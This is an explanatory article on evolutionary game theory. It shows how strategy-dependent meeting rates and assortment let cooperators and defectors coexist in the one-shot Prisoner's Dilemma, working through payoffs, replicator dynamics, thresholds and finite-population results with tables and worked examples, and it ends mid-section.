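# How Unequal Meeting Rates Let Cooperators and Defectors Coexist in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma

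## Why defection wins when everyone meets at random

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it its name and the story of two prisoners who can each betray the other. In the one-shot version, the players choose without knowing each other's choice and meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round.

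Evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in the 1970s, applies such games to populations. Each individual carries a fixed strategy instead of reasoning about the game, and strategies that earn higher payoffs spread, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because others copy them. In the simplest model, where everyone meets at random, defectors always take over. This makes cooperation a puzzle, because it is common in nature. For example, meerkats stand guard for their group, and fish approach predators to inspect them. But if an individual's chance of meeting a cooperator depends on its own strategy, cooperators and defectors can sometimes coexist.

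### The payoffs

T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each entry below is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
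|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In each column the lower entry is larger, so defection is the better reply to both choices. Many authors also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that players in a repeated game cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. This condition has no role when players meet only once.

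The donation game is a special case with simpler algebra. A cooperator gives up c to give the partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. That gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Switching from cooperation to defection therefore gains a player c, whoever the partner is. With the standard payoffs, the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

### What happens under random mixing

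Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population. Under random mixing every individual meets a cooperator with probability x, whatever it plays itself. The average payoffs are then:

- cooperators: xR + (1 − x)S, which is 3x with the standard payoffs
- defectors: xT + (1 − x)P, which is 1 + 4x

Defectors therefore earn x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) more than cooperators on average, or 1 + x more with the standard payoffs. Both T − R and P − S are positive in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and x and 1 − x cannot both be zero, so defectors earn more in every mixture of the two types.

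The replicator equation links these payoffs to change over time. Under it, a strategy's share grows when its average payoff exceeds the population's average. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, work through the case of two strategies, where the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when only one type is present, because the other type has no members to reproduce, and largest when the two types are equally common. The sign of the bracket determines the direction of change, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always negative.

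| Share of cooperators, x | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3 | – | 3 |

A population that starts with 99% cooperators earns an average payoff of nearly 3. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, so they spread, and the average keeps falling until it reaches 1.

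In the donation game, a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb, so defectors earn c more at every x. Traulsen and Hauert solve this case exactly and find that the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−ct) over a time t. With c = 1, a population of 99 cooperators to each defector reaches an even split after about 4.6 units of time and 99 defectors to each cooperator after about 9.2. These times are the same whether b is twice the cost or a thousand times the cost, because random mixing spreads the benefit that cooperators create evenly over both types.

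### Stability, and a picture of it

The population can rest at x = 0 or x = 1 because one strategy is missing at each end, but a rest point is stable only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. A lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3, so defection spreads. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1, so cooperation dies out.

A strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium if it does strictly better against itself than any other strategy does against it. Defection is one because P > S, but cooperation is not because T > R. Maynard Smith's notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy is slightly weaker. It allows a newcomer to do equally well against the incumbent, as long as the incumbent does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Every strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, so defection is too. The Stanford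 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that evolutionary stability is equivalent to there being some threshold share below which any group of newcomers earns less than the incumbents.

With two strategies, we can draw all of this on a line from x = 0 (all defect) to x = 1 (all cooperate). Arrows show which way the population moves. A filled circle marks a point the population returns to after a small disturbance, and an open circle marks a point it moves away from.

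```
                x = 0                   x = 1
dominance         ●─────◄─────◄─────◄─────○
coexistence       ○─────►─────●─────◄─────○
two stable ends   ●─────◄─────◄─────○──►──●
```

- **Dominance:** in the Prisoner's Dilemma defectors gain ground from every starting point.
- **Coexistence:** in the snowdrift game, where two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather shovel alone than stay stuck, payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0 give a stable mixture at x = 1/2.
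- **Two stable ends:** in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone, a hunter who goes for the stag earns 4 with a partner's help and 0 without it, a hare earns 3 either way, and cooperators die out if they start below x = 3/4.

The stag hunt payoffs come from Bergstrom's *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002). The open circle at 3/4 marks an invasion barrier, an unstable mixture. Cooperators spread only if their share exceeds it. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) names the games by the order of their payoffs, with S above P in the snowdrift game and R above T in the stag hunt.

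Under random mixing, the difference between the two average payoffs is linear in x, so it crosses zero at most once, and its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine the outcome. If cooperators do better when rare and worse when common, the two types coexist. In the reverse case, x = 0 and x = 1 are both stable. The difference is zero at x = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P), which is 1/2 for the snowdrift payoffs and −1, an impossible share, for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

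### Who meets whom

The argument against cooperators used the order of the payoffs and one claim about encounters, namely that both types meet cooperators equally often. To relax that claim, let p be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q the probability that a defector's partner cooperates. Cooperators do better on average when

pR + (1 − p)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

Under random mixing, p = q = x. The economist Theodore Bergstrom named the difference α = p − q the index of assortativity in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*. It is a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one.

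With the standard payoffs, the test becomes 3p > 1 + 4q. If a quarter of defectors' partners cooperate, more than two thirds of cooperators' partners must do so. Once half of defectors' partners cooperate, defectors average 3, the same as a cooperator who meets only cooperators, so no value of p is high enough. Cooperators therefore need to meet one another often, and defectors must meet cooperators less than half the time.

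*Redefining Fitness* (2025) identifies p = q = x as the approximation behind the standard replicator equation. It notes that many familiar extensions, including games with more than two players, continuous strategies and payoffs nonlinear in x, keep this approximation because they still draw partners independently of a player's own type. Bergstrom proves a general version of the result for groups. Suppose that groups of any size form, that their founders play a Prisoner's Dilemma that determines how many descendants each leaves, and that the population then disperses and regroups. If a cooperator and a defector have the same chance of landing in each kind of group, the defector leaves more descendants in every kind, and so more in total. The only stable outcome is a population of defectors. Cooperation can survive in such a model only if the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma or if a player's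 type affects whom it is grouped with.

Cooperation can survive random meeting if the payoffs change so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a model of Maynard Smith's that Bergstrom discusses, two mice drawn at random found a colony in each haystack, and their descendants stay until harvest. Aggressive mice eliminate timid ones within a haystack, but a haystack of timid mice produces 1 + K times as many descendants as an aggressive one. If K is below 1, the founders play a Prisoner's Dilemma and the timid mice vanish. If K is above 1, a timid mouse paired with another timid mouse leaves more descendants than an aggressive mouse would in its place. The founders are then in a stag hunt, and timid mice spread if their share x is above the invasion barrier of 1/K.

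A third strategy can have a similar effect. Traulsen and Hauert describe a game played in randomly formed groups, where cooperators contribute to a common pool, defectors share in it without contributing, and some individuals abstain for a small fixed income. Cooperators recur in endless cycles, provided that contributions to the pool more than double in value. When most individuals abstain, the groups that do form are so small that each contribution returns at least its full value to the contributor. *Redefining Fitness* concludes that the replicator equation with random mixing rules out cooperation, which is true of the two-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma but not of every social dilemma.

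In the donation game the general test simplifies a great deal. Cooperators earn pb − c and defectors earn qb, so cooperators do better exactly when

αb > c.

Only the difference between p and q matters here. If the benefit is three times the cost, α must exceed one third. The rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favors helping a relative when the benefit times the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost.

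Cooperators do slightly worse in a finite population than in an infinite one because individuals don't play against themselves. In a population of N individuals with i cooperators, a cooperator has i − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, while a defector has i. So α is −1/(N − 1), and the cooperators' disadvantage is c + b/(N − 1) instead of c. This disadvantage also appears in Traulsen and Hauert's formula for the chance that cooperators take over a finite population by luck when selection is weak. That chance is always lower than it would be if payoffs made no difference.

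### Counting the mixed pairs

The values of p and q are not free to vary independently if everyone has the same number of encounters. Take 100 individuals in 50 pairs, 40 of them cooperators. If 12 cooperators have a defector for a partner, then 12 defectors must have a cooperator for a partner. So p = 28/40 = 0.7, q = 12/60 = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Cooperators average 2.1 with the standard payoffs and defectors 1.8, so cooperation spreads. In general, counting the mixed pairs from each side gives the pair-balance condition

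x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q.

Combined with the definition of α, it fixes both probabilities: p = α + x(1 − α) and q = x(1 − α). Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, uses these to write the cooperators' lead for any payoffs as

S − P + α(R − S) + x(1 − α)(R + P − S − T).

In the donation game the last bracket is zero, which leaves αb − c. With the standard payoffs the bracket is −1, so the α that cooperators need depends on their share of the population, x. When half the population cooperates, α must exceed 3/7, and this threshold rises with x.

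Pair balance fails when cooperators and defectors interact at different rates. It can also fail when individuals pick their partners and only the encounters they start count towards their payoff. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of the population is of one type and nearly everyone picks a partner of the other type, so the common type starts about nine times as many mixed encounters as the rare type.

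Without balance, α is also harder to interpret. Izquierdo and colleagues consider a half-and-half population in which cooperators meet cooperators 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and defectors meet cooperators 60% of the time (q = 0.6). Here α is positive, at 0.1, yet defectors meet other defectors only 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. The test αb > c for the average payoff per encounter still holds, because deriving it doesn't require balance. For payoffs such as 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, one has to know how often each kind of pair meets, because x and α no longer determine p and q.

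## Meeting rates that depend on strategy

Taylor and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Non-Uniform Interaction Rates*, let the meeting rate depend on the two players' strategies. Two cooperators interact at rate r_CC, a cooperator and a defector at rate r_CD, and two defectors at rate r_DD. The rest of the setup stays the same, so the model reduces to random mixing when the three rates are equal. If players meet others with their own strategy often enough, cooperators and defectors can coexist in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

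### From rates to payoffs

When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets cooperators at a rate proportional to r_CC·x and defectors at a rate proportional to r_CD·(1 − x). Dividing the rate for cooperators by the total gives p, the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates. The same step for a defector gives q:

p = r_CC·x / [r_CC·x + r_CD·(1 − x)]

q = r_CD·x / [r_CD·x + r_DD·(1 − x)]

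Taylor and Nowak assume that reproduction depends on an individual's average payoff over many encounters. Cooperators therefore earn pR + (1 − p)S and defectors earn qT + (1 − q)P, as before. But x now appears in the denominators of p and q, so these payoffs are curves in x instead of straight lines.

Multiplying all three rates by the same number changes neither p nor q, so only the ratios between them matter. As long as cooperators and defectors meet at all, we can set r_CD = 1 and express the other two as multiples of it. The like-with-like ratio K = r_CC·r_DD/r_CD² then becomes r_CC·r_DD.

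The next table shows what each type earns with the standard payoffs when r_CC = r_DD = 3, which gives K = 9.

| x | p | q | α = p − q | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 2.89 | 4.00 |

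Cooperators do better in the middle of the range and worse near both ends because the index of assortativity α is largest at an even split and shrinks to zero as either type becomes rare. Members of a very rare type have nearly all their encounters with the other type, even if they meet each other three times as readily. In Grafen's 1979 model, by contrast, α is the same at every x, and the payoffs stay linear.

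Cooperators and defectors also have different numbers of encounters here. At x = 0.7, a cooperator has 1.5 times as many as a defector. Averaging removes this difference from the payoffs. Whether payoffs are averaged or added can affect the result. In *Effect of interaction strength on the evolution of cooperation*, Feng, Li and Yan (2012) add them and find that a constant cut in mixed encounters can create an invasion barrier but never a stable mixture.

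### Why equilibria come in pairs

At an interior equilibrium, the two types earn the same. To find such points, subtract the defectors' payoff from the cooperators' and put the result over a common denominator. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the difference is the sign of the numerator. With r_CD = 1, this is

−r_CC(T − R)·x² + [K(R − P) − (T − S)]·x(1 − x) − r_DD(P − S)·(1 − x)².

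Each term compares a cooperator's payoff from one encounter with a defector's payoff from one encounter. If both have cooperating partners, the defector earns T − R more, which accounts for the x² term. If both have defecting partners, the defector earns P − S more, which accounts for the (1 − x)² term. If each has a partner of the other type, the defector earns T − S more. The cooperator earns more, by R − P, only when each has a partner of its own type, and K is the weight on that case.

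Near x = 0, the (1 − x)² term outweighs the others because they contain a factor of x. This term is negative for any positive r_DD, since P > S, so a few cooperators in a population of defectors always earn less than the defectors, however large r_CC is. Taylor and Nowak prove more generally that a strict Nash equilibrium cannot be invaded at any positive meeting rates. Near x = 1, the x² term outweighs the others, and it is negative because T > R. A few defectors can therefore always invade a population of cooperators.

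Cooperators thus earn less than defectors both when they are very rare and when they are nearly the whole population. If they earn more at some frequency in between, the difference in payoffs must cross zero twice. A quadratic has at most two roots, so there are either two interior equilibria or none, apart from the borderline case where the curve just touches zero.

```
              x = 0                                   x = 1
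K below ρ²      ●─────◄─────◄─────◄─────◄─────◄─────○
K above ρ²      ●──◄──○─────►─────►─────●─────◄─────○
```

The lower equilibrium is an invasion barrier. Cooperators die out if their share of the population starts below it. If their share starts between the two equilibria, it rises to the upper one, which is the stable mixture. The share falls to the same mixture if the population starts out almost entirely cooperative.

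### How large K has to be

It is easiest to solve the quadratic in terms of the odds z = x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector. Dividing by (1 − x)² and changing the signs gives

r_CC(T − R)z² − [K(R − P) − (T − S)]z + r_DD(P − S) = 0.

This equation has two positive roots when the bracket is positive and its square exceeds 4K(T − R)(P − S). Taking square roots turns the two conditions into one:

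(R − P)K − 2√((T − R)(P − S))·√K − (T − S) > 0.

That is a quadratic in √K. Its positive root is Taylor and Nowak's ρ, and the condition for coexistence is K > ρ², where

ρ = [√((T − R)(P − S)) + √((R − S)(T − P))] / (R − P).

With the standard payoffs, ρ = (√2 + √12)/2 ≈ 2.44, so K must exceed about 5.95. If r_CC and r_DD are equal, both must be more than about 2.44 times r_CD. At that threshold, in a population split evenly between cooperators and defectors, about 71% of each type's encounters are with its own type.

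In any Prisoner's Dilemma, R − S and T − P both exceed R − P, so ρ is greater than 1. Mixed pairs must therefore meet less readily than like pairs, in the sense that K is above 1. If K is 1, then p = q at every x and defectors win, even if the three rates differ.

In the donation game, the formula becomes ρ = (b + c)/(b − c). Shehata (2011) works out this case in *On stability in dynamical Prisoner's dilemma game with non-uniform interaction rates*, where the threshold for K is ((b + c)/(b − c))². The threshold is 9 when the benefit is twice the cost, 4 when it is three times the cost and about 1.5 when it is ten times the cost.

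The donation game test αb > c gives the same threshold. When r_CC and r_DD both equal r, α peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals (r − 1)/(r + 1). Cooperators can do better than defectors at some value of x only if this peak exceeds c/b, which means r > (b + c)/(b − c). The barrier and the mixture are the two values of x at which α equals c/b.

### Two worked examples

Take the standard payoffs again with r_CC = r_DD = 3 and r_CD = 1. Then K = 9, which is above 5.95, and the equation for the odds is

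6z² − 13z + 3 = 0.

Its roots are z ≈ 0.263 and z ≈ 1.904, which correspond to x ≈ 0.21 for the barrier and x ≈ 0.66 for the stable mixture. At the mixture, 85% of cooperators' encounters and 39% of defectors' encounters are with cooperators. Both types earn about 2.55 on average, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators and 1 in a population of only defectors.

With the same rates in the donation game and b = 3, c = 1, the equation is

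3z² − 14z + 3 = 0.

The barrier is at x ≈ 0.18 and the mixture is at x ≈ 0.82. These values add up to 1 because defecting gains the same amount against either kind of partner, so when the rates are equal, replacing z with 1/z leaves the equation unchanged. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, which lowers the value of x at the mixture.

### What each rate does

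K determines whether a stable mixture exists, and the two rates used to calculate K determine where the mixture lies. The equilibria below all use the standard payoffs, r_CD = 1 and K = 9.

| r_CC | r_DD | Barrier | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

In the last row, cooperators meet cooperators and defectors at the same rate, and they survive because defectors meet each other so often. This case ends with the largest share of cooperators of the three, but the population must start with 44% cooperators to get there. In the first row, cooperators meet each other nine times as readily as they meet defectors, so a small group of them can become established. But defectors have no special tendency to meet each other, and they end up in the majority.

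Raising either rate while holding the other fixed lowers the barrier and raises the cooperators' share at the mixture. When both rates are large, the barrier depends almost entirely on how easily rare cooperators find one another, and is close to (P − S)/[r_CC(R − P)]. The mixture then depends almost entirely on how often rare defectors meet other defectors, and the defectors' share there is close to (T − R)/[r_DD(R − P)].

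### When cooperators and defectors never meet

If r_CD = 0, cooperators meet only cooperators and earn R, while defectors meet only defectors and earn P. No one earns T or S, the two payoffs that make defection attractive. Since R > P, cooperators spread from any starting share, however small, until they take over.

Making mixed encounters rarer brings the model towards this case without ever quite reaching it. With the standard payoffs and r_CC = r_DD = r:

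| r, as a multiple of r_CD | Barrier | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

Any given starting share of cooperators is above the barrier once r is large enough. But for every finite r, a small enough share dies out, so a population of defectors remains stable. The model therefore explains how cooperation lasts once it is reasonably common, but not how the first cooperators in a population of defectors could spread, unless mixed encounters are absent or something else raises the cooperators' share above the barrier.

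### Where the pair first appears

As K rises past ρ², the barrier and the mixture appear together at a single point and then move apart. At that point the quadratic has a double root. The product of its roots is r_DD(P − S)/[r_CC(T − R)], so the odds are the square root of that product. For equal like-with-like rates, the share of cooperators there is

x* = √(P − S) / [√(T − R) + √(P − S)].

Taylor and Nowak give the general form of this expression in their analysis of all two-strategy games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they put the share at 1/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.41 and mistakenly state in their conclusion that it does not depend on the payoffs. Their formula gives 0.41 only when T − R is twice P − S, as it is for the standard payoffs. In the donation game, T − R and P − S both equal c, so the share is 1/2, as Shehata also derives. Depending on the payoffs, the share can be anywhere between 0 and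 1.

| T, R, P, S | ρ | K must exceed | Share at which the pair appears (equal rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.44 | 5.95 | 0.41 |
| 7, 5, 1, 0 | 1.72 | 2.97 | 0.41 |
| 3, 2, 0, −1 (donation, b = 3, c = 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 10, 9, 0, −1 (donation, b = 10, c = 1) | 1.22 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 10, 9, 4, 0 | 1.87 | 3.50 | 0.67 |

The slip does not change the threshold or the equilibria above it, but it would mislead anyone who took 41% as the smallest share of cooperators possible in a stable mixture. Even with the standard payoffs, r_CC = 9 and r_DD = 1 give a stable mixture with only 39% cooperators.

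### Which payoff changes matter

Adding the same amount to all four payoffs raises both types' averages equally, so the dynamics don't change. Multiplying all four by a positive number changes the speed of the dynamics but not the equilibria. Taylor and Nowak show that a third kind of change, which has no effect on the dynamics under random mixing, does affect them when meeting rates depend on strategy.

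Suppose everyone who meets a cooperator receives a bonus of 2, so that T and R rise from 5 and 3 to 7 and 5. Under random mixing, the two types meet cooperators equally often, so the bonus doesn't change the difference between their payoffs. When K is above 1, cooperators collect the bonus more often than defectors do. The first two rows of the table show that the bonus halves the K required for coexistence, from 5.95 to 2.97. K = 1 is the only value at which such a bonus has no effect at any x.

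In the donation game, a larger b equally raises what both types get from a cooperating partner, so the size of b doesn't affect how fast cooperators disappear under random mixing. With unequal meeting rates, the threshold for K falls to about 1.004 when the benefit is a thousand times the cost, so a very slight tendency for like to meet like is enough for cooperators and defectors to coexist.

### Other two-strategy games

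The same formula covers every game between two strategies. If each strategy does better when rare, as in the snowdrift game, there is one stable mixture at any positive meeting rates, and the rates change only its proportions. With the snowdrift payoffs used earlier, tripling the rates at which cooperators meet cooperators and defectors meet defectors raises the share of cooperators from 50% to 89%, and cutting those rates to a third lowers it to 11%. Population structure that brings cooperators and defectors together can therefore reduce cooperation in a snowdrift game. Taylor and Nowak connect this to earlier simulations in which cooperators on a grid became intermixed with defectors.

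If each strategy is the best reply to itself, as in the stag hunt, both pure populations are stable and the meeting rates move the barrier between them. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, the barrier falls from 75% to 50% when each strategy meets its own kind three times as readily as the other, and higher rates lower it further. Game theorists call the strategy with the larger range of winning starting points risk-dominant. Taylor and Nowak propose a test that accounts for meeting rates, in which a strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the other when the two are equally common. In this stag hunt, hunting stag is risk-dominant when each strategy meets its own kind more than three times as readily as the other.

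Unequal meeting rates can change the type of game only when one strategy is dominant, and even then not always. A pair of equilibria appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma when K is large, and in another group of games when K is small. Suppose strategy A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 4 against B. B is the better reply to both strategies, but A earns more than B when the two meet. If mixed encounters are common enough to bring K below 1/9, A earns more than B on average at intermediate frequencies, and the two can coexist.

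Unequal rates can also let a rare strategy invade an evolutionarily stable one if both earn the same against the stable strategy. Suppose A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, and B earns 1 against A and 2 against B. When B is rare, the strategies' payoffs differ only through encounters with B players, in which an A earns 2 more than the usual 1 and a B earns 1 more. Under random mixing, both have such encounters equally often, so A resists invasion. But B can invade if B players meet each other often enough, which requires K to exceed 2. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot be invaded this way because P is strictly larger than S.

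### What chance adds in a finite population

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, which never crosses the barrier between its stable states by chance. In a finite population, individuals sometimes switch to the strategy with the lower payoff, and a run of these switches can move the population from one stable state to the other.

Quan and Wang (2013), in *Some Analytical Properties of the Model for Stochastic Evolutionary Games*, apply Taylor and Nowak's payoffs to a population of N individuals who change strategy one at a time. Individuals switch to the strategy with the higher payoff at a rate proportional to the difference in payoffs, plus a small amount of noise, and switch to the other strategy only through noise. Because noise can always reintroduce a missing strategy, neither is lost permanently. Over a very long time, the population visits every state, and the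 share of time it spends in each doesn't depend on where it started.

As the noise shrinks towards zero, the population spends almost all its time in the stable state that is harder to leave. Let i₁ be the number of cooperators at or just below the barrier, and i₂ the number at or just below the mixture. The population needs i₁ + 1 steps against the payoffs to leave a state of all defectors, and i₂ − i₁ to leave the mixture. Quan and Wang find that it spends almost all its time in the mixture if i₂ > 2i₁ + 1, and in all-defection if i₂ < 2i₁ + 1. In a large population, the mixture is therefore the long-run state if its share of cooperators is more than twice the barrier's.

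For ten individuals with the standard payoffs and r_CC = r_DD = 3, i₁ is 2 and i₂ is 6. Since 6 is greater than 5, the population spends nearly all its time with six or seven cooperators. With r_CC = 1 and r_DD = 9, K is still 9, but i₁ is 4 and i₂ is 8, and the long-run outcome is all-defection. The rates that allow the largest share of cooperators in an infinite population therefore give cooperators the worst long-run prospects in a noisy one, because the barrier they must cross is so high. Just above the threshold ρ, a mixture can also exist without being the long-run outcome. For equal rates in a large population with the standard payoffs, a mixture exists once r exceeds 2.44 but is the long-run outcome only once r exceeds about 2.62.

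This matters less in larger populations. In a group of ten with r_CC = r_DD = 3, cooperators need three steps against the payoffs to get from extinction to the far side of the barrier. In a population of 100, they need 21. If each of those steps is much less likely than a step back, crossing takes so long that the starting point still determines the outcome in practice.

Without mutation or noise that brings lost strategies back, coexistence in a finite population is always temporary. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a 2022 review of work on cancer, explains that any strategy must eventually take over or die out. The useful quantity is then the chance that a single newcomer takes over. If each step down is d_j times as likely as a step up when j individuals carry the new strategy, that chance is

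1 / (1 + d₁ + d₁d₂ + … + d₁d₂···d_(N−1)).

Suppose that d_j is e raised to the power of the defectors' lead in average payoff. This is a common way to model copying, and it makes payoffs matter a great deal. In a population of ten with the standard payoffs, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about one in 860,000 under random mixing and about 7.5% with r_CC = r_DD = 3. The probability would be 10% if payoffs made no difference. At the same unequal rates, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators about 28% of the time. Unequal rates therefore remove most of the cooperators' disadvantage without giving them an advantage.

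In *Stochastic analysis and optimal control of a donation game system*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2023) let the costs and benefits of the donation game fluctuate at random. They derive conditions on the meeting rates and the size of the fluctuations under which the equilibria remain stable.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *The σ law of evolutionary dynamics in community-structured populations*, connect the meeting rates to a general result about finite populations. Corina Tarnita and colleagues had shown that, when payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, many kinds of population structure can be summed up in one number, σ. Cooperators are more common than defectors over the long run if

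σR + S > T + σP.

Tang and colleagues consider a population split into communities, with migration so rare that a newcomer's strategy has either taken over a community or vanished before the next migrant arrives. They count the games that each type plays as a single mutant's strategy spreads, and conclude that σ measures how much more often players meet their own type than the other type. To check this, they set r_CC = r_DD = r in the donation game. The pair of equilibria appears at r = (b + c)/(b − c), the same value at which σ becomes large enough for selection to favor cooperators.

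That match depends on the payoffs of the donation game. The condition with σ holds when cooperators earn more than defectors in an evenly split population where like meets like σ times as often as unlike. In the donation game with equal rates, the barrier and the mixture lie at equal distances on either side of 1/2, so cooperators earn more at an even split whenever both exist. With the standard payoffs, both first appear at r = 2.44, at a cooperator share of 0.41, and the mixture reaches 1/2 only at r = 2.5. Between those values of r, cooperators can persist as a stable minority, although the condition with σ favors defectors.

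## A fixed extra chance of meeting one's own kind

In Taylor and Nowak's model, the index of assortativity α shrinks to zero when either type is rare. An older family of models keeps α the same at every x. In the standard example, relatives interact. A cooperator paired with its sister has a good chance of facing another cooperator, however rare cooperators are, because both may have inherited the behavior from the same parent. Neighbors can also be alike if the young settle close to where they were born. When α is constant, a rare cooperator meets another with probability α instead of almost never, which can let cooperators spread from very small numbers.

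### Relatives and the size of α

The biologist William Hamilton worked out the argument for relatives in 1964. A gene that makes a parent care for its young can spread because each of the young has a half chance of carrying the same gene. Full siblings are as closely related as parent and child, so a gene for helping siblings can spread in the same way. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness. Without inbreeding, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

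The rule matches the donation-game test αb > c because r and α measure the same thing. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, defines relatedness as the probability that the recipient carries the helper's gene, above the gene's frequency in the whole population. A relative can also carry the gene by coincidence, but a stranger is just as likely to, so the difference p − q removes that chance.

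Bergstrom calculates α for siblings who each copy one of their two parents, chosen at random. The parents themselves pair up at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and behave alike. Otherwise they copy different parents, and their behaviors are independent. So p = 1/2 + x/2 and q = x/2, and α is 1/2 at every x.

The same reasoning covers some of the variants that Bergstrom lists. If parents tend to resemble each other, with an index of assortativity m between them, siblings who copy different parents are also alike more often than chance, and α rises to (1 + m)/2. If each child instead copies a random stranger one time in ten, both siblings copy a parent 81% of the time and copy the same parent in half of those cases, so α falls to 0.405.

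A similar result holds for animals that carry two copies of each gene. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, considers two offspring of one mother who share a father with probability s, and a rare gene that has its effect even when an animal carries only one copy. Half of the carriers got the gene from their mother, and their sibling has it with probability 1/2. The other half got it from their father, and their sibling has it with probability s/2. On average, a carrier's sibling also has the gene with probability 1/4 + s/4, which is 1/2 if siblings always share a father and 1/4 if they never do.

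Alan Grafen added this kind of assortment to the general two-strategy game in 1979. In his model, an individual meets a copy of its own strategy with probability α and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The pair-balance formulas, p = α + (1 − α)x and q = (1 − α)x, then hold with the same α at every x.

*Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* traces the same structure to several games that Hamilton analyzed in 1971, and notes that Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza studied how α affects the stability of each strategy in 1982. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's assortment need not come from kinship. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a fraction of the population meeting its own type, perhaps because of population structure or partner choice, while the rest meet at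 random.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Models of Assortative Matching*, distinguishes this constant index from a process in which individuals meet at random but are more likely to pair up with their own type. The two can give the same α at one value of x, but they differ greatly when a type is rare. To produce α = 0.4, the meeting-rate model would need a like-with-like ratio K of about 5.4 in an evenly split population and about 113 in one with 1% cooperators.

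### One winner in the donation game

With a constant α, the cooperators' lead in the donation game is αb − c at every x, so one type takes over from any mixed start unless α equals c/b exactly. In that case every mixture would be a rest point, but none would be stable. Cooperators take over when αb is greater than c, so full siblings (α = 1/2) should help each other whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost, and half siblings (α = 1/4) whenever it is more than four times the cost.

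Coexistence is possible if people also copy one behavior more readily than the other. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, pairs meet at random and play the donation game. An individual then has a chance of copying someone else, who is its game partner with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. If both behaviors are copied with the same probability t, cooperators take over when

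c < b × a × t/(1 − t).

Although partners meet at random, the factor a × t/(1 − t) plays the role of α because the individuals a cooperator helps are also the most likely to copy its behavior. A stable mixture can occur only if defection spreads more readily by copying than cooperation does, so that payoffs and copying can favor opposite behaviors.

### When cooperators invade and when they take over

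For other payoffs the lead changes with x, but it remains linear, so its signs at the two ends determine the outcome. When cooperators are very rare, a cooperator meets another with probability α and earns αR + (1 − α)S on average, while defectors earn P. Cooperators can therefore invade if

α > (P − S)/(R − S).

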